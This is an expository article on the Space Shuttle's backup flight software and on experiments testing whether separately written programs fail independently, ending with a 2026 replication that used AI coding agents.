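A pilot engaged the BFS by pressing a button on either hand controller. The button operated switching circuits, the only hardware unique to the BFS, which transferred the flight-critical buses from the PASS computers to the backup. Any of the five computers could hold the BFS, but the fifth normally did. The *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook*, a training manual, describes a cockpit switch whose "backup" position identified the BFS computer to the circuits.

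One of Draper's early proposals for the Shuttle included an automatic switch to a full backup. NASA abandoned the idea because a software fault could trigger the switch too early. NASA left the decision to the crew instead, which removed this danger but added a delay. People cannot react within Klausman's 120 milliseconds, so in the most sensitive moments of flight the BFS could help only if the vehicle stayed controllable while the pilots noticed the problem and pressed the button.

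Once engaged, the BFS immediately read the current state of the vehicle's subsystems, so that its first commands would not jerk the control surfaces or overstress them. It also restarted its software and checked critical command sequences, such as those for stage separation. A PASS failure or the abrupt transfer of the buses could have interrupted such a sequence. If a sequence had not run properly, the BFS repeated it from the beginning.

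The BFS used the same restart method when it detected an error in its own hardware or software. It restarted at the beginning of a new processing cycle and kept trying if the error returned. This made sense for the BFS because the Shuttle had no third program to fall back on. Restarting would have worked best against brief disturbances, because a solid fault, which recurs whenever the same conditions do, would probably have stopped the program again.

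Once engaged, the BFS no longer depended on PASS. The crew could not return to PASS until the Shuttle was in orbit or on the ground.

The BFS would take over only after a massive failure, when the vehicle might already be close to its limits. But its standard test cases came from PASS testing, and few began in such conditions. Engineers therefore devised about 100 more "stress cases" and combined them into 37 test runs. All but a few succeeded, and Chevers attributes the failures to procedural errors or misunderstandings of the test's purpose. NASA later cancelled a plan to engage the BFS in orbit and fire an engine with it, partly because the flight schedule was full and partly because ground tests had given it high confidence in the system.

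### Why the temporary backup stayed

By the time of the first orbital flights, NASA expected to need the BFS only until the test flights ended. Removing it would have saved weight and power and simplified the system. John Garman, of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division, thought the backup had probably done more harm than good.

Near the end of the test flights, NASA examined the discrepancy reports for PASS, which recorded cases where the software did not meet its specification. The number of reports rose and fell with the number of changes to the program. But even where changes were few, the reports seemed to decline exponentially instead of stopping abruptly. Humphrey and Price took this as a sign that hidden errors could survive for a long time.

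An exponential decline means that the number of reports falls by the same proportion in each equal period. If it halves every six months (an invented figure) and the last six months produced 40 reports, the next periods will produce about 20, 10, 5 and so on, or another 40 in total. At that rate, however long the program has flown, it will still reveal as many errors as it did in the last six months. Most may be harmless, but engineers cannot use the trend to set a date after which they can assume that none remain.

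PASS also kept changing, and each change could introduce new errors. According to Tomayko, more than half of its modules changed during the first 12 flights as NASA asked for improvements. NASA expected many more changes and concluded that it would need the BFS for a long time.

This was a reasonable conclusion, although the reports showed only that PASS still contained mistakes, not whether the BFS would survive the next serious one. The reasoning also differed from the assumption that the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board later criticised, that software is correct until shown to be faulty. NASA did not treat PASS as correct just because it had flown successfully a few times.

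### From separate contractors to one

PASS and the BFS still had separate developers in 1993. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) identifies IBM as the developer of PASS and Rockwell's division in Downey, California, as the developer of the BFS, and describes the two systems as "essentially independent".

Both programs later came under one contractor, United Space Alliance, which supported Shuttle operations for NASA. According to a NASA document, Shuttle flight software was one area of a much larger contract with the company. Orr, who wrote a history of the PASS project, and Klausman, the technical manager for the BFS, both worked there. The date of the change is uncertain, but it may well have happened between 1993 and 1998, when aerospace companies were consolidating and, as Orr recalls, the PASS workforce was least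 stable.

The two programs remained distinct after their developers came to share an employer. They already had different code and operating systems, and Klausman's title suggests that the BFS kept some management of its own. But NASA had relied on separate companies and separate locations to keep the programmers semi-isolated, and the developers now worked for the same company. The separation by location was also in doubt, because NASA was already planning in the 1980s to bring BFS development into the government software facility in Houston where IBM worked on PASS. Later changes to the two programs may therefore have been less independent than the original code, although there is no direct evidence that they were.

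### Orion's backup flight software

NASA used a similar design for Orion, the spacecraft that carries astronauts to the Moon. Four redundant flight computers run the primary software, and a different kind of computer runs the backup. *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)* (Hirsh and Gupta, 2023) calls the backup "even more dissimilar" than the Shuttle's, because its hardware, operating system and developers all differ from those of the primary system. The backup has fewer than 40,000 lines of hand-written code, while NASA's *Avionics and Software* (2026) gives more than 750,000 lines for the primary computers. Unlike the Shuttle's BFS, it takes over automatically. It sends commands continuously during critical phases, but the spacecraft ignores them unless the primary computers fail or stop sending their own. It is meant to keep the crew safe for about three hours while the primary software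 recovers. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, it ran during entry but never took control, because all four primary computers worked normally. The version for Artemis II also covered launch and orbit. That mission flew in April 2026 (Howell, 2026, *What comes after the moon?*) and took four astronauts around the Moon and back safely (NASA, 2026). NASA's description of the avionics, updated that September, does not mention the backup taking control.

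## What the Shuttle backup would have caught, and what it cost

No Shuttle crew ever engaged the BFS in flight, though Jenkins, in *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle*, records eight flights in 1977 on which a NASA research jet used BFS software for practice landing approaches. Judging the backup's value therefore means asking, for each known mistake in PASS, what would have happened if the crew had engaged it.

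*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reviews the software errors that could have killed a crew. For each error, it gives the conditions that would have triggered it and whether engaging the BFS would have helped. James Orr had tested parts of PASS before the first flight and later contributed to NASA's estimate of its risks.

### The error record

Orr describes 15 errors individually. Engineers and crews discovered all of them between the first flight, in April 1981, and the first flight after the Challenger accident, in September 1988. Most could take effect only during an engine failure or another emergency.

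| Result of engaging the BFS | Errors | Of these, errors that could have struck on an actual flight |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 6 | 3 |
| It works if the crew notices in time or the vehicle is still recoverable | 4 | 2 |
| It works only within a four-second window | 1 | 0 |
| It cannot help, because the thrusters have no propellant | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong data from PASS misleads it | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 6 |

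For three of the four errors in the second row, the BFS would have helped only if the crew noticed that PASS was malfunctioning. One of these errors mattered only if a main engine failed within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition. PASS's count of the engines that had been working started at zero instead of three, so PASS would not have raised the thrust of the other two engines, and the Shuttle would have drifted onto a path with dangerous loads or heating. In another, PASS would not have warned the crew that one of the smaller manoeuvring engines had failed. The fourth error in the row could have made PASS run ascent and entry control modules together after a very early loss of engine power, probably causing serious control problems. The BFS should have worked in that case if the crew engaged it while the vehicle was still recoverable.

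The error with the four-second window came closest to causing an accident. To drop the solid boosters, PASS sent an "arm" command and then a "fire" command to a switching unit. By 1984, accumulated changes to PASS had created a one-in-six chance that two software modules would run in the same cycle and upset the timing between the commands, even if nothing else failed. Engineers expected the switching unit to handle this, but a test in August 1984, hours before a planned launch, showed that it would not. The same software had been aboard on 26 June, when a launch was aborted six seconds before lift-off, after the main engines had started. If the Shuttle had flown that day and the boosters had stayed attached, the crew would have had four seconds to engage the BFS before PASS cut the power to the boosters.

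In the last row of the table, PASS itself worked correctly. Before launch it sent the BFS four numbers that adjusted the steering for the day's winds, but not in the order the BFS was programmed to read them. If the crew had engaged the BFS during ascent, its guidance would not have worked correctly. Engineers found the mistake the first time they ran that version of PASS together with the BFS.

Orr also reproduces an older tally of 17 errors instead of 15. The PASS team compiled it while the Shuttle was still in service, counting every "Severity 1" code error it had released to laboratories or crew trainers since 1981, however unlikely the error was to occur. Crews flew exposed to six of the 17. Another seven never flew, one was aboard only for a launch attempt, and three were in code that could not yet run. Orr's list of 15 also contains six errors that could have occurred in flight, so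 the net difference of two comes from errors that never endangered a crew.

The count is an imperfect measure of the BFS. Crews or engineers engaged the BFS in a simulator for at least two of the six errors in the first row, but some of Orr's other verdicts are a specialist's judgement. The review covers errors in PASS, so it doesn't show how often the BFS would have contained the same mistake. It also leaves out the period before the first flight, when the team corrected 2,764 errors. Orr estimates that about 55 of those could have killed a crew, but no record shows what the BFS would have done.

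### The 1981 simulator lock-up

In 1981, a fuel spill loosened tiles on the Shuttle and delayed its second flight by about a month. The crew used the time to train further in the simulator in Houston, as Jack Clemons of IBM told Spector and Gifford in *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*. On 30 September they practised an emergency landing at Rota, in Spain, after a simulated failure of all three main engines. When the software switched to the phase for flying back through the atmosphere, all four PASS computers froze, and a large X appeared on every display they controlled. After 10 seconds the crew engaged the BFS, which took over successfully.

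The error came from a module that controlled the interconnect, a set of valves through which the thrusters could draw propellant from the manoeuvring engines' tanks. The module needed several passes to finish and used a stored number to choose which section of code to run next. According to Orr, the error appeared only if the computers detected the third engine's failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second engine's. In that case the module stopped partway and started again without resetting the number.

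The number now matched none of the module's sections. The program did not check for this, so each computer jumped into unrelated code. That code eventually corrupted the computer's status word, which holds the address of the next instruction and the settings for interrupts (signals that make the processor stop and handle something urgent). The corrupted word indicated an arithmetic overflow and switched on an interrupt that PASS normally kept off. The operating system logged the overflow and restored the same corrupted word, which immediately indicated the overflow again. This cycle repeated every 345 microseconds, and no other part of PASS ran again.

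Voting could not help, because all four computers held the same leftover number. The BFS ran different code and kept working. The crew could also see immediately that something was wrong, and none of the Shuttle's hardware had been damaged. The same error had been in PASS on the first flight five months earlier.

IBM had seen a few milder errors of the same kind, in modules that needed several passes and went wrong when interrupted. It asked three recent graduates to find a way to detect others. The graduates wrote seven questions to ask about any such module, and programmers applied them to all of PASS. Clemons said this turned up about 35 possible problems, of which 17 were real (not the same 17 as in Orr's tally). One would have removed a safety check on the solid boosters during ascent.

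### The propellant interconnect error

The audit should also have caught another error in the interconnect, but somebody apparently looked at the variable responsible and wrongly dismissed it. In some emergencies the Shuttle had to get rid of propellant, partly by burning it in the rear thrusters with the interconnect open. PASS had two valve sequences for this, one for an "intact" abort, in which the Shuttle could still reach a runway or orbit, and one for a "contingency" abort, after more than one main engine had failed. Both sequences left the valves in the same positions but moved them in different orders. The contingency sequence was meant to keep propellant flowing to the thrusters throughout.

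If a second main engine failed within 1.5 seconds of the start of the intact sequence, PASS changed a key value while the sequence was still running. PASS could then command the thrusters to fire when no propellant could reach them. When they did not fire, it would mark them as failed and stop using them. With only one main engine left, the Shuttle needed those thrusters to control its roll.

Orr concludes that engaging the BFS would not have led to recovery because the thrusters would have had no propellant. In the lock-up, PASS stopped but left the Shuttle's equipment usable, whereas in this case it would have kept running and left the equipment in a state that no program could have fixed in time.

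At least 24 missions flew with this error. IBM found it in March 1986, six weeks after the Challenger accident, while working on a change for the Shuttle's next computers. Testers had missed it because simulators rarely ran contingency aborts and the error could occur only during a single 1.5-second period in each ascent. The requirements for moving from one kind of abort to the other were also unclear, which may have led the earlier auditor to dismiss the case as impossible.

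The other two errors that the BFS could not have helped with also involved the interconnect. One came from a mix-up of units in 1982. PASS should have stopped a propellant dump when the Shuttle's acceleration passed 0.05 g, which is 1.61 feet per second squared. Somebody supplied the limit as 1.61, and the program treated it as 1.61 g. The team had inspected the code for this change but released it without testing. A crew in the simulator found the mistake before the software flew.

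A simple count of errors therefore makes the BFS look somewhat more useful than it was. Orr puts the chance of the conditions behind the lock-up at less than 1 in 240, and gives the same limit for the 1986 interconnect error. But the lock-up needed three engine failures and a gap within a half-second range, while the interconnect error needed only two failures and a gap within a 1.5-second range. The interconnect error, which the BFS could not fix, was therefore probably more likely than the lock-up, though both were very unlikely.

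### Noticing the failure and handing over

For the BFS to save a crew after a PASS failure, three things had to go right:

P(saved) = P(crew hands over in time) × P(vehicle is still recoverable) × P(BFS then works correctly).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each were 90% (an invented figure), the BFS would save the crew in 73% of PASS failures. Making the BFS program perfect would raise this only to 81%, because the outcome also depends on how visible the failure is and how quickly it does damage.

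Crews learned to watch for Xs on the displays, strange movements of the vehicle and several computers losing synchronisation. In at least three of the six errors in the first row of the table, PASS computers would have stopped or probably lost synchronisation, giving the crew a clear sign. Most software failures are less obvious. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* extended an earlier count to 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023. In 85% of them the software produced wrong output rather than none, close to the 88% in the smaller sample.

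IBM engineers told Spector and Gifford that a crew unable to switch to the backup within about 10 seconds "needn't bother". At an acceleration of three g, the registers that added up the Shuttle's change in speed would overflow in about that time, and the Shuttle would lose about 1,000 feet per second of velocity. The crew in the 1981 simulation took the full 10 seconds, although they were not accelerating at that rate because all three engines were out.

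The 10-second rule applied if PASS stopped sending commands. If PASS had instead swung the engine nozzles to their limits at the moment of greatest air pressure, the crew would have had 400 milliseconds to respond, which is too little time to diagnose a fault and press a button. Ariane 5's main computer gave this kind of command on Flight 501, and the launcher broke up about two seconds after its SRIs failed.

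The crew also had good reasons to hesitate before engaging the BFS. During ascent and entry they could not return to PASS, so a mistaken engagement would replace four working computers with one. *Assessment of the Backup Flight System FMEA/CIL* (Prust, Ewell and Hinsdale, 1988), a review for NASA after the Challenger accident, reports that the BFS was also worse at handling broken sensors. The Shuttle had three inertial measurement units, and the BFS normally used the middle of their three values. But if it lost communication with the second or third unit, it relied on the first, even if that unit was giving bad readings. The BFS also read only the commander's rudder pedals, with no substitute if they failed.

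Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, writes that a crew in doubt would normally stay with PASS. This was sensible because a false alarm was much more likely than a real failure of the whole primary system. But it meant the crew would wait for strong evidence, and some of the errors on Orr's list would have become unrecoverable before that evidence appeared.

### The risk estimates

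NASA later estimated how likely a fatal software error had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), whose figures Orr quotes, used 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at different points in the programme.

| | First flight, 1981 | STS-133, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the crew and vehicle from any cause | 1 in 12 | 1 in 90 |
| Chance of a catastrophic flight software error during ascent | 1 in 600 | 1 in 4,400 |

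Software made up only about 2% of the total risk in both years, but it ranked seventh among the individual risks on the first flight and sixth by STS-133. The two software figures are not quite comparable, because the 1981 figure counts only cases in which the ejection seats also failed to save the crew, and later Shuttles had no ejection seats. The chance of a catastrophic software error on the first flight was therefore higher than 1 in 600, and the improvement was greater than the sevenfold difference in the table.

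We can learn little about the BFS from these estimates, because Orr's summary does not show how much the BFS was assumed to reduce the risk. Suppose it could rescue the crew from half of all catastrophic PASS errors. If the 1 in 4,400 figure already includes this benefit, the risk without a backup would have been 1 in 2,200. If not, the risk with the backup would have been 1 in 8,800.

The flight record cannot settle the question either. Over the Shuttle's 135 missions, a risk of 1 in 4,400 per flight gives a 97% chance of no such loss, and a risk of 1 in 2,200 gives 94%, so either risk would probably have produced a record without a fatal software error. The estimates also depend partly on Orr's analysis of PASS errors, so they do not independently support his conclusions.

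### Development costs and the delayed first launch

NASA bought the BFS through an amendment to Rockwell's contract for the orbiter, so its price is hard to separate from the vehicle's. Some of the difficulties it caused are clearer. Rockwell's team had to review every existing PASS requirement and change request to see whether it applied to the BFS, and then keep up with new ones. The company had no dedicated facility for developing the software, which made sense for the small landing-test version but not for a program of almost 100,000 words. Chevers says the BFS was a "virtual basket case" during the first six months of one series of tests.

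Testing the BFS also took time on shared equipment away from testing PASS. Before the first flight, the teams could run only three single-computer tests at once, or one three-computer test. Orr had to run an 18-hour test of a PASS calibration program in weekly three-hour sessions, so each run took six or seven weeks.

Having a backup caused its most public problem on 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first Shuttle was due to lift off. When technicians switched the BFS to its ascent program, it could not synchronise with PASS, and NASA called off the launch.

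The trouble had started about 30 hours earlier, when technicians switched on the first PASS computer. That computer needed the current time to set a starting time for its regular processing, so that its cycles would line up with the Shuttle's telemetry. PASS computers normally took the time from the first entry in a queue of scheduled tasks, which was the same in every computer and always close to the current time. They didn't use their own clocks because slight differences between the clocks could have made them act in different cycles. Only the first computer to start, with no tasks yet in its queue, was supposed to read its own clock.

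About two years before the flight, programmers had added a routine that ran before this calculation and contained a short delay. The delay put an entry in the queue, so the queue was no longer empty and the first computer did not read its clock. At first this did no harm, because the entry was close enough to the current time. About a year later, programmers lengthened the delay from 50 to 80 milliseconds to fix an unrelated problem. The calculation could then go wrong during 15 milliseconds of every second, a 1 in 67 chance each time somebody started the first computer.

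On this occasion the computer started in that period. It used the time in the queue as the current time, so the starting time it had calculated appeared to be in the past. The operating system moved overdue tasks forward by whole cycles, and almost all PASS processing therefore ran one cycle, or 40 milliseconds, late.

A few tasks did not depend on the calculated start. One was the regular check for commands from Mission Control, which ran on time and so came one cycle early relative to everything else. The BFS checked that PASS requested data at particular moments. When requests came at the wrong moment, the BFS treated them as errors and stopped reading data from two of the four groups of data lines that carried flight-critical information.

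Switching the computers off and on again cleared the problem, and the Shuttle flew on 12 April. Chevers writes that NASA also made a modification, but Garman and the IBM engineers describe only the restart. Engineers later turned computers on repeatedly in a laboratory and reproduced the fault on the 75th attempt. It had apparently occurred in another laboratory about four months before the flight, but nobody there could repeat it.

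The mistake was in PASS, but it mattered only because the Shuttle had a backup. PASS had run normally for 30 hours, and Garman was sure the fault was not critical to flight. Lining up the cycles with the telemetry mainly made it easier to analyse data afterwards. Chevers adds that the Shuttle could have flown safely without the restart, because the BFS would have ignored the mistimed data and corrected itself once engaged. But nobody could establish that until several days after the launch, and NASA could not reasonably have flown with an unexplained fault between its two flight programs.

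The backup also contributed to the fault. PASS and the BFS scheduled tasks differently, so late in development programmers had tied most of PASS's regular tasks to a common cycle counter to help the BFS follow PASS. They left out a few, including the check for commands. The omitted tasks caused trouble only in combination with the start-up error, which would not have disrupted the BFS on its own.

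### Garman's criticism and NASA's reply

Garman, the deputy chief of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division, wrote in 1981 that the BFS had certainly made the Shuttle more reliable against a failure of the shared primary program. But he said people still argued about whether the Shuttle as a whole was any more reliable than it would have been if PASS had matured alone. He said the BFS might be a "complicating factor" or a "crutch", though almost everyone working on PASS felt more comfortable having it.

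He later put it more strongly, telling Tomayko that the backup had probably done "more damage to the system as a whole". His reasons were that PASS developers felt less pressure, because the crew's survival no longer depended on their program alone, and that fitting two different kinds of operating system together had forced compromises in PASS.

According to Humphrey and Price, NASA answered that PASS still contained hidden errors and that further changes would add more, which was also why it had kept the BFS after the test flights. Tomayko reports that the backup's protection against a shared software error was worth more than the weight, power and complexity NASA could have saved by removing it. These reasons explain why PASS still needed a backup, but they do not fully answer Garman's question of whether the backup had itself made such errors more likely.

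There is little sign that PASS developers became careless. According to Jenkins, NASA spent slightly over $1,000 per line on PASS, when government software typically cost about $50. Jenkins also reports 0.11 undiscovered errors per 1,000 lines after the Challenger accident, compared with 10 to 12 in typical critical software. The PASS figure looks too low, because Orr reports that the program still contained more than 300 errors at the time of the accident. That is about 0.6 per 1,000 lines if PASS had roughly 500,000 lines, as Jenkins's cost figures imply. Even at that rate, PASS had far fewer errors than typical critical software. It might have had fewer still without a backup, but nobody can test that.

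The compromises helped to delay the first launch, but Garman notes that the first direct effect of making PASS more regular was to improve its efficiency. Among Orr's 15 errors, only the wrongly ordered wind data clearly came from having a second program, and it could have hurt a crew only if they already needed the BFS. But the BFS would have worked in six cases and might have worked in five more. Garman could still be right if the compromises created dangerous errors in PASS that nobody traced back to the backup. Where Orr gives causes, though, they are mostly rushed changes, values that programmers forgot to reset and unclear requirements for emergencies, all of which PASS would have faced even without the BFS.

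## Whether separately written programs fail independently

The Shuttle had two separately written flight programs, and no crew ever switched to the second in flight, so its record is not enough to estimate how often such programs fail together. To measure this, researchers have asked dozens of people, and more recently dozens of AI systems, to write their own versions of the same program, and have then run every version on the same inputs.

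### The claim behind N-version programming

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, with its separate teams and majority vote, in 1978.

Suppose each program fails on a proportion *p* of inputs, and the failures are independent. Three programs fail as a group when at least two of them fail:

P(majority fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or roughly 3p² when *p* is small.

If three programs fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, their majority vote fails on about three inputs in a million. With five such programs, the vote fails only when at least three of them do, which happens on about one input in 100 million.

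These figures depend entirely on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) quotes Avižienis on the method's "fundamental conjecture", which is that separate programming efforts would make similar, simultaneous errors improbable. He did not say how improbable, so nobody could test the conjecture. But engineers who multiplied the programs' failure rates were assuming statistical independence, which has an exact definition and can be tested.

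Some advocates also hoped to save on testing, because they expected voting to make up for the weaknesses of each program. One suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of programs in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling. If the two railway programs gave different results, the signals turned red. This was a safe response to a mistake in one program, but it gave no protection if both gave the same wrong result.

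### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, ran the first large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they had nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points from a radar, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values.

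An earlier experiment with the same problem had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and answered questions by email. Each finished program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from every program.

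Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had checked much more thoroughly. They counted a failure whenever any of the 241 values differed or the program crashed. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would take about 20 years of service.

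Most of the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average program failed on about 700.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate. If program *i* fails on a proportion *pᵢ* of inputs and the failures are independent, then

P(none fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

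A similar formula gives the chance that exactly one program fails, and the remaining probability is the chance that two or more fail together. At the measured failure rates, independent programs should have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, but these programs did so on 1,255. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

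Writing the programs at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs also failed on all 71. The paper's tables imply that an average pair from different universities failed together on about 11 inputs, and an average pair from the same university on about 15. If the programs had failed independently, both averages would have been below one. Experience did not guarantee separate failures either, since the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

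About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the specification required. Three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student recognised only one of these angles. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification.

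They concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem. They cautioned that other problems might give different results, and said N-version programming could still be worthwhile if engineers did not assume independence when calculating its reliability.

### The critics and the 1990 reply

Avižienis and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), rejected even this conclusion. They described the experiment as a casual classroom exercise and argued that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that they had followed the method as Avižienis had defined it. They also compared their programs with those from other experiments:

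| Experiment | Programs | Inputs | Average failure rate, one program | Average failure rate, three programs voting | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | rejected |
| Chen, UCLA | 7 | 32 | not reported | 0.10 | not tested |
| Kelly, UCLA | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Later UCLA study | 6 | 1,000 | not reported | not reported | not tested |
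| NASA, four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | rejected |

Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the comparison with Kelly's programs may be unfair, because Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. But the table is evidence against the charge that their own programs were unusually poor.

The critics also thought 200 tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only screened programs for entry into the experiment. They doubted that more testing would have helped much. In another experiment, extensive testing had tended to miss the faults that made programs fail together, perhaps because people who design tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

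Another objection was that a system has not failed when two of its three programs give different wrong answers, because there is no majority and the system does not act on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson thought this was still a failure because the system had not done its job. Which view is right depends on the application. A railway can turn its signals red, but a rocket in flight has no equivalent. The distinction did not affect this experiment's results, which were identical when Knight and Leveson repeated the voting separately for each output value.

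The later UCLA study looked more favourable to N-version programming. Its teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. But a voting system compares outputs, and two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. Some joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults in apparently unrelated parts of the programs. The UCLA researchers did not test whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Their 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to differ.

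The best evidence in this dispute came from the NASA experiment, which David Eckhardt and colleagues described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, its programmers used a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the analysis. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. A stricter development process might still reduce the number of joint failures, but neither side had tested two processes on the same problem.

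### Why separate teams still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together even when their programmers work in perfect separation. The joint failures therefore do not necessarily mean there was a lapse in separation, such as a conversation or a shared textbook.

They imagined all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. The difficulty of an input *x*, written *d(x)*, is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. If *d(x)* is 0.1, one program in ten fails on *x*.

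Choose one program at random and run it on a random input. Its chance of failing is the average difficulty, E[d]. Now choose two programs independently. On a particular input *x*, each fails with probability *d(x)*, and knowing that one has failed says nothing more about the other. Both therefore fail on *x* with probability *d(x)*². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this square. Since the variance of *d* is defined as Var(d) = E[d²] − E[d]²,

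P(both fail) = E[d²] = E[d]² + Var(d).

E[d]² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another, and it is never negative. Two programs therefore fail independently only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

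Suppose that 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of zero. A single program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, or one in 1,000. Two separately written programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in 10,000. This is 100 times the rate of one in a million expected if they failed independently, but a tenth of the rate for two identical copies. If one program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other program's chance of failing rises from 0.1% to 10%.

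The same average difficulty can give very different results, depending on how it is spread:

| How difficulty is spread | One program fails on | Two programs both fail on |
|---|---|---|
| Every input has d = 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% of inputs have d = 0.1, the rest 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% of inputs have d = 1, the rest 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, every program fails on the same inputs, so a second program is no better than a copy. Knight and Leveson's programs were between the extremes. Their counts imply that an average pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The figure would have been about 0.4 if the programs had failed independently, and about 700 for two copies of an average program.

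If either of two programs can do the job alone, the system fails only when both fail. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the example of a nuclear reactor with two separate protection systems, each able to shut it down. Majority voting reduces failures less. In the example with 1% hard inputs, three voting programs would fail about once in 3,600 inputs, and one program alone would fail less than four times as often.

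Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many voting programs a designer might need to get less than one failure in a billion. They assumed that programs failed on average twice in 10,000 inputs and that some inputs were harder than others. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but the model required 17. They also found that if more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding voters makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

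The result is an average over all the programs that might be written, so it does not describe any particular pair. Two programs may happen never to fail on the same input. But engineers cannot establish this by showing that the teams were separate, and they rarely have enough programs to measure the difficulty of each input. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that no one can claim a pair will fail only once in a million demands just because each program fails once in 1,000. Engineers have to test the pair itself to estimate how often both programs fail together.

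Testing can show that a system meets a modest reliability target. About 4,600 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. A target of one in a million requires about 4.6 million. Civil aircraft must meet a target closer to one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

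### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, dropped this assumption. They considered two teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, *d*_A and *d*_B, and the formula becomes

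P(both fail) = E[d_A] × E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if inputs that are hard under one method also tend to be hard under the other. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. If the inputs that are hard under method A are easy under method B, the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose that in the earlier example each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, again with a difficulty of 0.1. If the two sets are the same, both programs fail on one input in 10,000, as before. If half of each set overlaps, the programs fail together on one in 20,000. If the sets do not overlap, the programs never fail together. The rate of joint failure is as low as the one in a million that independence predicts only if no more than a hundredth of each set overlaps.

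This gives engineers a reason to require different methods, not just separate teams. The Shuttle's backup software scheduled its tasks differently from the primary software. But engineers can't use the theory to work out which inputs are hard for each method. A new language may prevent some coding slips without correcting a programmer's misunderstanding of the geometry. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to distribute different methods among programs for certain systems that need only one program to work. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule without conditions that were impossible to check in practice.

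### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Cost was always a serious obstacle to N-version programming, because writing three programs costs roughly three times as much as writing one. AI has revived interest in the method by making programs much cheaper to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which are tools that let an AI model write, run and correct code. The agents used 23 models between them and made 69 attempts in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

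Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. These failures appear less correlated than those in the students' programs, with about four times as many joint failures as expected instead of about ten times.

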